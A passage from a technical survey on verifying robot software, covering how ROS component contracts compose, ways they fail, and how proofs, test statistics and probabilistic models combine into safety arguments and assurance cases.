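One solution is to order the events instead of the nodes. On the nuclear rover, Navigation's arrival at waypoint k depends on the Agent's k-th command, and the Agent's next command depends on that arrival. The nodes depend on each other in a circle, but the events form a chain that starts with the first command, which depends on no arrival. If every move succeeds and the radiation stays low, induction over k shows that the rover reaches all 12 waypoints. RCL can't express this argument, because nothing in a contract connects a particular output to the input that triggered it. Luckcuck and colleagues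 plan to add a notation for this.

*Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) reviews existing rules for such cases. Misra and Chandy's approach covers safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. For "eventually" properties, Pnueli proposed well-founded induction, which relies on a quantity that cannot keep falling forever, such as the number of waypoints left. Stark's rule handles non-circular sets of "eventually" properties, and McMillan's handles circular ones. Abadi and Lamport require the steps a component can take to be restrictive enough to imply what it eventually does, so a guarantee about the distant future can't rest only on another component's guarantee about the distant future. The 2015 paper, which constructs contracts automatically, favors stating properties over time instead of describing individual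 steps.

### Two nodes on one velocity topic

Suppose a path follower guarantees that it commands 0.5 m/s until the end of the path, and another node guarantees that it commands zero speed whenever an obstacle is within 1 m. Both publish ten times a second on the topic that controls the wheels, and the latest message sets the speed. Near a barrel, the commands alternate between 0 and 0.5 m/s. If the wheels respond quickly, the rover averages 0.25 m/s and hits a barrel 1 m ahead after about four seconds. The bugs that Qin and colleagues collected from ROS 2 projects include a case of several nodes publishing on one velocity topic.

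The join rule for ROS contracts can hide this problem. It requires a proof that the publishers' guarantees together imply the wheels' assumption. If an engineer uses one variable v for the speed, since there is only one topic, the guarantees near the barrel are v = 0 and v = 0.5. These contradict each other, and a contradiction implies anything, including the wheels' assumption. Luckcuck and colleagues expect the separate verification of each node to keep such trivially true implications out of the calculus, but here both nodes would pass their checks. The calculus also deliberately leaves open how concurrent streams interact, for example when one is faster than the other.

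The usual remedy is an arbitration node. Each source publishes on its own topic, and only the arbitration node publishes to the wheels, choosing a command by priority. Since v then appears in only one contract, the contradiction can't arise. The interceptor in *Safe-ROS* is a simple version with two inputs, the planner's commands and a stop signal.

If the obstacle node publishes only when it detects something, the arbitration node can't distinguish a crashed obstacle node from a clear path. The obstacle node should therefore publish continuously, and the arbitration node should stop the rover if the messages cease. Someone also has to check that no other node publishes directly to the wheels, because the arbitration node can't prevent that.

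### Three meanings of "arrived"

On the nuclear rover, the Agent believes that it has arrived when move_base reports success. For Navigation, arrival means that the estimated position matches the goal. The Radiation Sensor needs the rover to be physically at the waypoint, because otherwise the reading is for a different place. If all three contracts use a true-or-false variable called "arrived", they fit together even though the variable means something different in each.

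Distances show the mismatch. Suppose Localisation guarantees an estimate within 0.30 m of the true position, and Navigation guarantees that the estimate is within 0.25 m of the goal on arrival. The sensor needs the rover to be within 0.30 m of the waypoint. Then

|true − goal| ≤ |true − estimate| + |estimate − goal| ≤ 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 m

which is too far for the sensor. The engineer could fix this by tightening both limits to 0.15 m, but only after noticing that they have to add up.

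*Safety assurance of an industrial robotic control system using hardware/software co-verification* (2021) models connections of this kind explicitly. It describes the software in RoboChart and the hardware in Simulink, and links them through platform mappings, which define how the software's inputs and outputs relate to sensors and actuators. Engineers can verify each model with its own tool, then combine the results to check a property of the whole system. For the rover, a mapping could define "arrived" as a distance between estimate and goal and set a separate limit for the estimation error, which engineers would still have to measure.

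### Assumptions that nobody checks

Some assumptions are neither guaranteed by any component nor covered by any test. For the grid rover, Bourbouh and colleagues assume that the navigation system and the hardware interface run at similar frequencies. This is true by construction in the Lustre model, where all components run in lockstep, but on a robot, separate programs run at their own rates. If the interface ran ten times for every run of the goal-reasoning agent, the recharge flag could switch on and off again without the agent detecting it. The formal requirement to head for the charger would then not apply, because it applies only when the agent detects the change.

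Tools can also create assumptions. In the grid rover study, when a requirement mentioned only a component's inputs, the software that generated the contracts made it an assumption instead of a guarantee. Bourbouh and colleagues give the example of a requirement to choose the charger as the goal when the recharge flag is set. Another component must then guarantee this, in this case the goal-reasoning agent, and the team verified a simple version of that agent. Otherwise, other components would have relied on a requirement from the hazard analysis that no one had verified.

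If someone has written down an assumption and no node guarantees it, the composition rules keep it in the derived property. The nuclear rover's property, for example, still contains the condition that the radiation reading isn't negative. An engineer can list each leftover condition beside the test or monitor that covers it and look for gaps. Luckcuck and colleagues think monitors for such environmental conditions would be a useful extension of VANDA.

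A derivation from the contracts can't reveal assumptions that the contracts leave out. The nuclear rover's contracts, for example, don't mention that the barrels stay where the map shows them, although the robot depends on this.

### Nodes that wait for each other or undo each other's work

To save processor time, a localisation node might publish a new position estimate only after the rover has moved 20 cm. A planner might send a movement command only after receiving a new estimate. Each contract is reasonable on its own, but together they prevent the rover from ever moving, because each movement needs an earlier estimate and each estimate needs an earlier movement. Publishing an estimate at start-up would fix this.

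Neither node can get stuck by itself, so an engineer has to check for deadlock in a model that contains both. Luckcuck and colleagues describe work that does this for GenoM, a framework for building robot software. It assembles GenoM components step by step, generates controllers to synchronise them, and uses model checking to look for deadlock in the result.

Deadlock checks miss nodes that keep running but undo each other's work. Suppose one node sends the rover to waypoint 9 whenever its battery is at least 50% charged, and another sends it to the charger whenever the charge is below 50%. The rover leaves the charger at 50%, drops below that after a few metres, turns back, charges to 50% and leaves again, so it never reaches waypoint 9. An arbitration node that always forwards the applicable command wouldn't help, because the two commands never apply at the same time. The rover needs a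 rule that depends on its history, such as staying at the charger until the battery is full.

### Battery charge as nobody's responsibility

Many components use the battery, but often no contract mentions how much charge is left. Suppose a rover starts a mission with 200 watt-hours, and the contracts limit the wheels to 120, the sensors to 50 and the computer to 40. All three can stay within their limits and the rover can still run out of charge before the mission ends, because the limits add up to 210.

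One answer is to make the battery a component. *A Semantic Model for Interacting Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) models a robot roaming in a field as three separate components: the robot, the battery and the field. The battery starts full, and its level falls and rises in proportion to the rates of discharge and charge. A contract for the battery can then limit the total that the other components draw from it.

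Another option is to include the battery charge in the planner's model. In *Machine Learning Meets Quantitative Planning* (2019), every movement command updates both the robot's location and its battery level. The system learns a model of the discharge rates from data about the robot's different configurations. The planner can then look for the fastest way to the target while tracking the charge. This removes the need for an unstated assumption about how much energy the wheels will use, but the plan's reliability depends on the accuracy of the learned rates.

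### Proving the battery property from above and from below

The grid rover allows a direct comparison of two ways to establish a property of the whole robot. Bourbouh and colleagues worked from the top down. Their hazard analysis rated the loss of the rover as catastrophic, so before attempting any proof they set the requirement that its charge stay above zero. Kind 2 then derived this requirement from the component contracts.

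The rover's design explains why the property can hold. The interface sets the recharge flag if the remaining charge b is less than p + c, where the plan to the goal uses p and the plan from there to the charger uses c. The rover therefore sets off only if b ≥ p + c, and it arrives at the goal with b − p ≥ c, enough to reach the charger. (To reach the charger with some charge left, it needs b > p + c.) This reasoning combines a battery reading, the charge used by two plans and a decision by the interface, and someone has to know the property to see that these belong together.

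When Luckcuck and colleagues applied their rules to the same rover from the bottom up, they could show only that it recharges fully when required, not that it never runs out of power. They call the two properties "fairly closely related", but neither implies the other. A rover whose battery dies on the way to the charger violates the second property but satisfies the first, because it never left the charger too early. The rover that shuttles back and forth around the 50% mark never runs out of power, but it doesn't recharge fully.

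The form of the rules is probably another reason for the difference, besides the lack of a target property to prove. Their conclusions are "eventually" statements, whereas never running out of charge is an "always" statement. Even if the interface had guaranteed a positive charge, the join rule would only show that the charge is eventually positive, which is also true of a rover that runs flat and is later towed to the charger.

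A target is also useful when the proof fails. Because two of their proofs had failed, Bourbouh and colleagues knew that collisions, and hot spots on larger grids, were still open questions. The bottom-up rules give no such warning, so a successful derivation looks complete even if nobody has asked about the battery.

The top-down method also has drawbacks. It does not cover hazards that the analysis missed, and the team had to adapt the rover's design to the proof. Engineers who assemble a robot from existing ROS packages may have no system specification and little freedom to change the parts. For them, the bottom-up rules are a practical way to check that the parts fit and to see which assumptions remain. But the top-down proof is better evidence for a hazard that engineers can name in advance. Engineers can also combine the two methods by writing down the battery requirement and trying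 to derive it from the contracts, which would show what the contracts lack.

Both directions depend on the estimated energy use. Suppose the rover has 40 units of charge and is expected to use 15 to reach the goal and 20 to get from there to the charger. It sets off because 35 is less than 40. If it uses 30% more than estimated, it reaches the goal with 20.5 units left but needs 26 to reach the charger, so it stops about four fifths of the way there. Bourbouh and colleagues planned for the rover to abort and return to the charger if its consumption differs from the assumptions. In this example, aborting at the goal would be too late. If 30% had been added to every estimate, the rover would have recharged first.

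### The Integration Property Language

Robots often contain several estimates of the same quantity. *IPL* (Ruchkin, Sunshine and colleagues, 2018) introduces the Integration Property Language for stating and checking properties that span several models. It gives the 2014 recall of General Motors ignition switches as an example of the harm mismatched designs can cause. The switch could turn off while the car was moving and disable the airbags, power steering and power brakes, and dozens of people died.

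Their case study is a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that runs on ROS. One model predicts the energy each movement uses, with linear equations fitted to data from the robot. In the other, a planning model, PRISM chooses a route while tracking the robot's location and charge. To limit the number of states, the planning model merges each turn with the drive that goes with it, whereas the power model treats turns separately. The robot may run out of power if the planner's energy estimates are too low, or recharge too often and miss a deadline if they are too high.

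The property that Ruchkin and colleagues wanted to check is, in simplified form:

for every drive, turn and drive that connect and need total energy E ≤ battery capacity, P_max(the planning model completes the route, starting with charge E + err) = 1

Here E comes from the power model, P_max is the highest probability the planner can achieve, and err is the disagreement the engineers allow. If the property holds, the planning model's requirement for such a route never exceeds the power model's prediction by more than err.

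A single model combining both would be too large to check, because it would have to use the power model in each of hundreds of thousands of planning states. Instead, the engineers turn the power model into a fixed list of tasks, each with a start, an end and the energy it uses. The tool first treats PRISM's answers as unknown and uses a logic solver to find which combinations of tasks could affect the result. It runs PRISM only for those, inserts the answers, and uses the solver again to check whether any combination violates the property. Ruchkin and colleagues proved that this procedure gives correct results. It always finishes if, for example, the task list is finite and the solver and PRISM can answer every query.

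The checks found three inconsistencies:

- The planning model didn't check whether the battery was sufficient for the last step, so on some missions the robot would have run out.
- One turn added energy to the battery, because of a bug in the program that generated the model.
- The models disagreed about very short tasks, because the power model's fitted line predicts some energy use even for a task that takes no time.

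Contracts for the two components would probably not have revealed the second fault. Luckcuck and colleagues combine only the nodes' more abstract contracts, not their detailed models, so a planner could satisfy a contract to produce routes within the robot's power budget even if its own figures were wrong. IPL compares the figures directly, but checking the larger missions took up to several hours, and someone has to update the task list whenever the power model changes.

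Two models can agree and still both be inaccurate. In simple cases, the robot needs an energy reserve equal to the power model's error plus the planning model's error plus the disagreement between the two. IPL establishes only that disagreement. The study also left out the energy the planner uses while computing, so neither model covers that part of the battery's load.

### Testing the whole robot

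Testing the complete software doesn't require anyone to predict how the parts will interact. Testers would notice the two nodes sending conflicting commands to the wheels the first time the rover approached a barrel, and the two nodes waiting for each other at start-up. They would take longer to notice the fault in the rover that shuttles to and from its charger, because it appears to be working.

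The faults a test can find depend on what the simulator contains and what the testers record. The nuclear rover completed 30 monitored rounds in the timing experiment, but none could have ended with a flat battery because the simulation doesn't include a battery. In the 47 Navigation drives, the team found the difference between the two meanings of "arrived" only because they compared the goal with the rover's true position in Gazebo instead of its own estimate. If a simulator makes the same orphan assumption as the design, such as sensors without noise, no number of runs will test that assumption.

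| Failure | Circular rules | Arbitration node | IPL | Whole-system tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular assumptions | Yes, with a delay or an order of events | No | No | Only if a bad value enters the loop |
| Two nodes on one topic | No | Yes | No | Yes, if both publish during the test |
| One word with several meanings | No | No | If two models describe the same quantity | If testers record the physical value |
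| Orphan assumptions | No | No | Only the assumption that models agree | If the test violates the assumption |
| Quantities that no component owns | No | No | If the models include the quantity | If the simulator includes it |
| Nodes that wait for or undo each other | Waiting only | Undoing only, if it remembers past choices | No | Yes, in a long enough run |

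## Combining proofs, probabilities and test results in one safety claim

Suppose an inspection rover's components fit together, and its engineers have four kinds of evidence. A proof shows that the rover never hits a barrel if its sensors, brakes and software behave as the model assumes. A timing analysis shows that it reacts within 200 ms if no callback runs longer than expected. In a test, its camera software missed no barrels in 300 trials. A probabilistic model gives a success rate, like the 88% for BERT 2's handovers. That rate is reliable if the model's failure rates are right. The operator wants to know how likely the rover is to hit a barrel, and none of the four results gives that probability alone.

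### Adding up the ways an assumption can fail

The results can be combined through their assumptions. If F is a failure and A means that every assumption holds, then

P(F) ≤ P(not A) + P(F | A)

A failure can happen while at least one assumption is violated or while they all hold. The probability of the first case is at most P(not A), the probability that at least one assumption is violated. P(not A) is in turn at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption is violated. The assumptions don't have to be independent. If two of them tend to be violated together, the sum counts that case twice, which makes the limit too high but never too low.

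In an example with invented numbers, F is a collision during one approach to a barrel, and A is the event that the camera software detects the barrel in time and the rover reacts within 200 ms. The proof shows that F cannot happen if A holds, so P(F | A) is zero.

The camera test consisted of 300 independent approaches without a miss. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rover misses at most 1% of barrels. For the reaction time, they have logs of 3,000 approaches in which every callback stayed within its expected execution time, and the same formula gives a limit of 0.1%. So

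P(F) ≤ 1% + 0.1% + 0 = 1.1% per approach

Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both are right may be only 90%. To reach 95% overall, the engineers could use 97.5% limits for each, which are 1.22% and 0.12%. The sum then rises to about 1.3%.

Almost all of the 1.1% comes from the camera. A better proof wouldn't lower it, but 3,000 camera trials without a failure, instead of 300, would lower it to 0.2%.

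The proof also assumes that the brakes are strong enough and that the running software matches the model. The engineers have no failure rate for either assumption, and leaving both out of the sum treats their failure rates as zero. The sum is therefore a limit only for the assumptions that someone has listed and measured.

### Per image, per approach and per round

A miss rate can be interpreted only if its unit is known, such as per image or per approach. If the 300 trials were single images instead of whole approaches, the 1% limit would apply to each image. The camera takes ten images a second, and the rover has two seconds in which it can still stop, so each approach involves 20 images. The chance of a collision would then depend on how the controller uses the images and on whether the misses are related.

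| What leads to a collision | How the misses are related | Limit per approach |
|---|---|---|
| The camera software misses the barrel in all 20 images | Independent | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| The camera software misses the barrel in all 20 images | All 20 miss together, for example because of glare | 1% |
| One missed image, because the controller then accelerates | Independent | 18% |
| One missed image, because the controller then accelerates | Never two misses in one approach | 20% |

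The first figure is absurd, and it comes from the same mistake as the 99.9995% in the first model of BERT 2, which treated each sensor reading as independent of the others. Testing whole approaches avoids the problem because each trial includes any correlation between the images.

The collision limit applies to each approach, so the limit for a whole round is higher. If a round includes 20 barrels, the inequality allows a collision on up to 22% of rounds, or about 20% if the approaches are independent. To reduce the camera's share of that to 1% per round, the engineers would need about 6,000 trials without a failure.

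The trials must be independent too. If the engineers approached each of 30 barrels ten times, and detection depends mainly on a barrel's colour and shape, they have about 30 independent observations, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. The trials must also resemble real use, since 300 approaches in a bright laboratory don't give a limit for a dark store.

### Contracts with probabilities

The ROS contracts described earlier allow no exceptions, so a camera that misses one barrel in a hundred violates its contract. In 2010, Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues published inference rules for contracts that hold with a certain probability. In simplified form, the basic rule has two premises:

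1. Component M₁ satisfies the property A with probability at least p.
2. Wherever A holds with probability at least p, component M₂ satisfies the property G with probability at least q.

The conclusion is that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G with probability at least q.

For the rover, M₁ could be the camera software, with p = 0.99. M₂ is the controller and the brakes, and the brakes fail on 0.2% of stops. In the worst case, the rover collides whenever the camera misses the barrel (1%) or the camera works but the brakes fail (0.99 × 0.2%), which gives q = 0.988. Under this rule, checking M₂ requires only p, not a model of the camera software.

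A model checker tests the second premise by searching the open choices in M₂'s model for a combination that keeps A's probability at p or above but lowers G's below q. The premise holds if no such combination exists. The search includes the worst timing of the camera's failures, so the rule does not assume that the camera misses barrels at random moments. But the rule treats p as a fact, whereas the 0.99 comes from tests and has its own confidence level.

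### Estimating at runtime whether the assumptions hold

The figures so far are averages over many approaches. A monitor can instead estimate whether the assumptions hold right now, as Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose for robots with neural network controllers. Their method has three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions.
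2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and adjust it until the outputs match reality. Of all the moments when the monitor outputs 0.8, for example, the assumption should hold in 80%.
3. Combine the outputs into one confidence that the verified guarantee applies.

The simplest way to combine two monitors' outputs is to multiply them. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, which is the probability that both assumptions hold if they are independent. If they aren't, the union bound still guarantees at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.70, so dropping the independence condition loses little here. With outputs of 0.6 and 0.5, however, the product is 0.30 and the guaranteed value is only 0.10. Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge that their independence condition becomes unsafe when two assumptions can fail for the same reason.

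They tested the method in simulation on a weak car that has to build up speed to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. In a third of the underwater vehicle's runs, one of its fins could jam, which violated an assumption. The table shows how well each output separated safe moments from unsafe ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

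| | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the starting or current state | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Monitor of the model's fit | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The gain for the underwater vehicle was small. The product was also overconfident, exceeding the actual share of safe moments by about 18 percentage points in the worst range of outputs for both systems. Stricter calibration removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision on safety.

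The experiments also show that the inequality can be fairly tight. When an assumption was violated, the car still succeeded 18% of the time and the vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time, so treating every violation as a failure overstated the risk only slightly.

### Test images inside a probabilistic model

A single miss rate is too crude for a robot that steers by camera, because small errors can add up over many steps. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and its neural network with a table of error rates. It studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. The network, TaxiNet, estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is heading.

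They ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers and sorted the results into a confusion matrix, which lists how often the network gives each answer for each true state. For the heading, it gives these rates:

| True heading | Network: straight | Network: left | Network: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

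A second matrix covers the distance from the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined both matrices with simple models of the controller and the aircraft in a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state at random. PRISM then computed the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees. The model's size doesn't depend on the network's size, and a check over 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds.

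In the published model, one failure occurs when the aircraft is on the centre line but heading left, and the controller turns it left again, past the limit. The controller does this if the network classifies the aircraft's position as right of the line (a 14.8% chance) and its heading as straight (4.3%). The chance of both errors is 0.148 × 0.043, or about 0.64% per step.

The controller would also order the turn if the network mistook a left heading for a right one while placing the aircraft on the line or to the right of it. The model gives this mistake zero probability because the network made it in none of 2,101 images. But by the formula used for the barrels, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%, which would raise the chance of failure in this state from 0.64% to 0.78%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their results, but left out the transitions that never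 occurred in the data. The interval calculation was also much slower, and could not go beyond four steps within two hours.

They then added a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and on those the network's accuracy was 76% for the heading, up from 70%, and 66% for the distance, up from 62%. This lowered the calculated risk. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of rejections. With a limit of three, the model gives a probability of 0.179³, or 0.6%, for three rejections in a row. This treats the rejections as independent, but in fog the next image would probably be rejected too.

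The same problem affects the whole model, because it draws the error at each step independently. A shadow that lasts for ten steps could cause ten network errors in the same direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the images are independent samples and that conditions do not change over time.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes the assumption of unchanging conditions by using a separate error model and Markov chain for each environment condition. For example, suppose a camera misses 0.5% of barrels in normal light and 5.5% in glare. If a tenth of the test images contain glare, the overall miss rate is 1%, but a rover that works all afternoon facing a sunlit window has a miss rate of 5.5%.

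*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds its error model from recorded runs, each with the true path and the estimated one. These runs at least contain the persistent errors that cannot be seen in separate images. The paper then checks the resulting safety guarantee against data from the place where the system is used. BERT 2's calibrated models lacked a similar test on new data.

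### Linking several probabilistic models

Many robots need more than one probabilistic model. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a tool that uses the result of one model as a parameter of another. According to the paper, earlier assume-guarantee methods handled only models of the same type with simple links between them.

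The main example is a robot arm that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. One model gives the probability that the arm takes the coat from its peg within 90 seconds. Another gives the probability that neural networks correctly identify whether the person is comfortable. A controller model sets how often to use a fast network and how often to use a slower, more accurate one. The last model uses these results to choose between slow and fast dressing so that failure is as unlikely as possible. The tool needed about three seconds for this.

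Two of these models depend on each other, because the monitoring accuracy affects the controller's choice of network, and that choice affects the accuracy. ULTIMATE turns such a loop into equations. In another case study, a motion sensor works better in bright light, and the lights respond to the sensor. With invented numbers, the sensor might detect movement with probability d = 0.6 + 0.3h, where h is the share of time with bright light, and h might equal 0.5d. The only solution is d ≈ 0.71 and h ≈ 0.35.

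More complicated equations can have several solutions. Calinescu and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns the correct value, but the proof refers to "the relevant solution" without showing that there is only one. When the equations have no simple algebraic form, the tool searches for the values that fit best, so its result is approximate.

The links also pass on only a number, which hides common causes. According to the paper, success in picking up the coat depends on the lighting. Poor lighting would probably also affect the camera that watches the person, but the dressing model treats the two probabilities as independent.

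The result also depends on the type of model. The coat model assumes that the time between attempts follows an exponential distribution, so very short and very long gaps are both possible. If the arm makes one attempt every 30 seconds on average, each succeeds with probability 0.8 and the arm never gives up, the model gives a probability of 1 − e^(−2.4), or 91%, for success within 90 seconds. An arm that takes exactly 30 seconds each time gets three attempts and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

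### Assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation

Some of the evidence has no number at all, such as a code review or a proof that two models match. An assurance case can include it, because it connects claims by argument and not only by arithmetic. The grid rover's team used one to bring its results together. Engineers often draw such cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. It has six main elements:

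| Element | Purpose | Example for the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to establish | The rover hits a barrel on at most 1.1% of approaches |
| Strategy | How a goal splits into smaller goals | Argue over the proof and each of its assumptions |
| Solution | Evidence for a goal | The record of 300 camera trials |
| Context | Information needed to interpret a goal | The layout of the store and the types of barrel |
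| Assumption | Something the argument takes for granted | Barrels don't move during a round |
| Justification | Why a step is acceptable | The test barrels are typical of those in the store |

The diagram has a general goal at the top and solutions at the bottom. It mainly helps readers see which evidence supports which claim. It does no calculation, so if an engineer wrote "per round" instead of "per approach" in the top goal, the diagram would look just as complete.

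### Filling an assurance case automatically

When engineers change a robot's software, its old verification results may no longer apply, and someone has to find and replace them in the assurance case. Yan and colleagues automate part of this for robots modelled in RoboChart.

An engineer writes each requirement by filling in one of nine templates in a requirements program called Kapture. The template determines which tool checks the requirement. FDR checks requirements about the order of events or about deadlines, PRISM checks those about probabilities or averages, and either FDR or Isabelle can check freedom from deadlock. A program turns the completed template into a formal statement, which the tool checks against the model.

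Each requirement also carries two links, one to the requirement itself and one to the claim that its check should support. When the result arrives, the program follows the links and replaces the old evidence or empty placeholder with the new result. The program also adds failed checks to the case, but without an explanation of what went wrong, so the engineer has to look for a counterexample in the original tool.

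Yan and colleagues applied this to four robots:

| Robot | Checks | Tool | Example of a requirement | Time for the automated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail robot | 3 | PRISM | At each office, the chance of running out of power is below 0.5 | 95 ms |
| Painting robot | 4 | FDR | The voltage set point becomes 0 when the 24-volt supply is off | 364 ms |
| Underwater vehicle | 1 | Isabelle | The safety monitor never deadlocks | 672 ms |
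| Screen-unscrewing robot | 4 | FDR | Every request for an image gets an image | 179 ms |

These times exclude the checks. FDR confirmed the painting robot's requirement on the set point. Where earlier studies had hand-written formal statements, the generated ones gave the same results.

The saving in labour is less clear. Filling in a template takes 5 to 10 minutes, according to Yan and colleagues. It replaces 3 to 10 minutes of writing the formal statement and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the case, so the two methods take about the same time at first. The template saves time when the software changes but the requirements don't, because the engineer can then repeat all the checks without writing anything new.

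A case filled in this way can also look stronger than it is. The mail robot's top claim is that it delivers the mail, but the three checks supporting that claim are the weak ones described in the RoboChart section.

One of the painting robot's hazards is that the controller keeps the voltage on after the power supply fails. Like the check on the gas detector's flag, the check on the robot's set point would pass a controller that froze and never changed the set point. The printed statement also continues with a different requirement's specification after the first power failure, so it would stop checking the set point. This may be a misprint, but templates should prevent this kind of error.

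The program inserts only "true" or "false" as evidence. For the mail robot, the case records that the probability is below 0.5 but not its value, so nobody could use it to add up risks as in the barrel example. Storing the computed probability and the assumptions behind it would fix this.

### What people still have to judge

The arithmetic and the tools leave several decisions to engineers and to the assessors who review their work:

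- Whether the list of assumptions is complete. An assumption that nobody has listed adds nothing to the sum, however likely it is to fail.
- Whether the test conditions match the place of use, and whether the trials were independent.
- Whether the formal requirement has the same meaning as the English one. Yan and colleagues' templates don't settle this, because the engineer still chooses the template and the events.
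- How much doubt to allow for a mismatch between model and software, which usually has no measured rate.
- Whether the final risk is acceptable.

Yan and colleagues list ISO 26262, for road vehicles, and the UK defence standard 00-55 among the standards that commonly require assurance cases. Luckcuck describes BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, which extends hazard analysis to psychological, societal and environmental harm. Designers should remove such hazards before the robot goes into use.

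For industrial robots, ISO 10218 requires a risk assessment, and engineers commonly rate safety functions, such as a protective stop, by the performance levels of ISO 13849. Level d, which is typical for robots, requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million hours of operation, or about 340 years, without such a failure. If the rover in the barrel example met 20 barrels an hour, its limit of 1.1% per approach would allow 0.22 collisions an hour, more than 200,000 times the rate of dangerous failures that level d allows.

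The failure-rate limits in ISO 13849 mainly concern hardware faults. For software, the standard sets rules for specification, coding and testing instead of a failure rate. A neural network that detects barrels in camera images can satisfy those rules and still miss some, so an engineer who relies on one to trigger the protective stop needs separate evidence of how often it fails.
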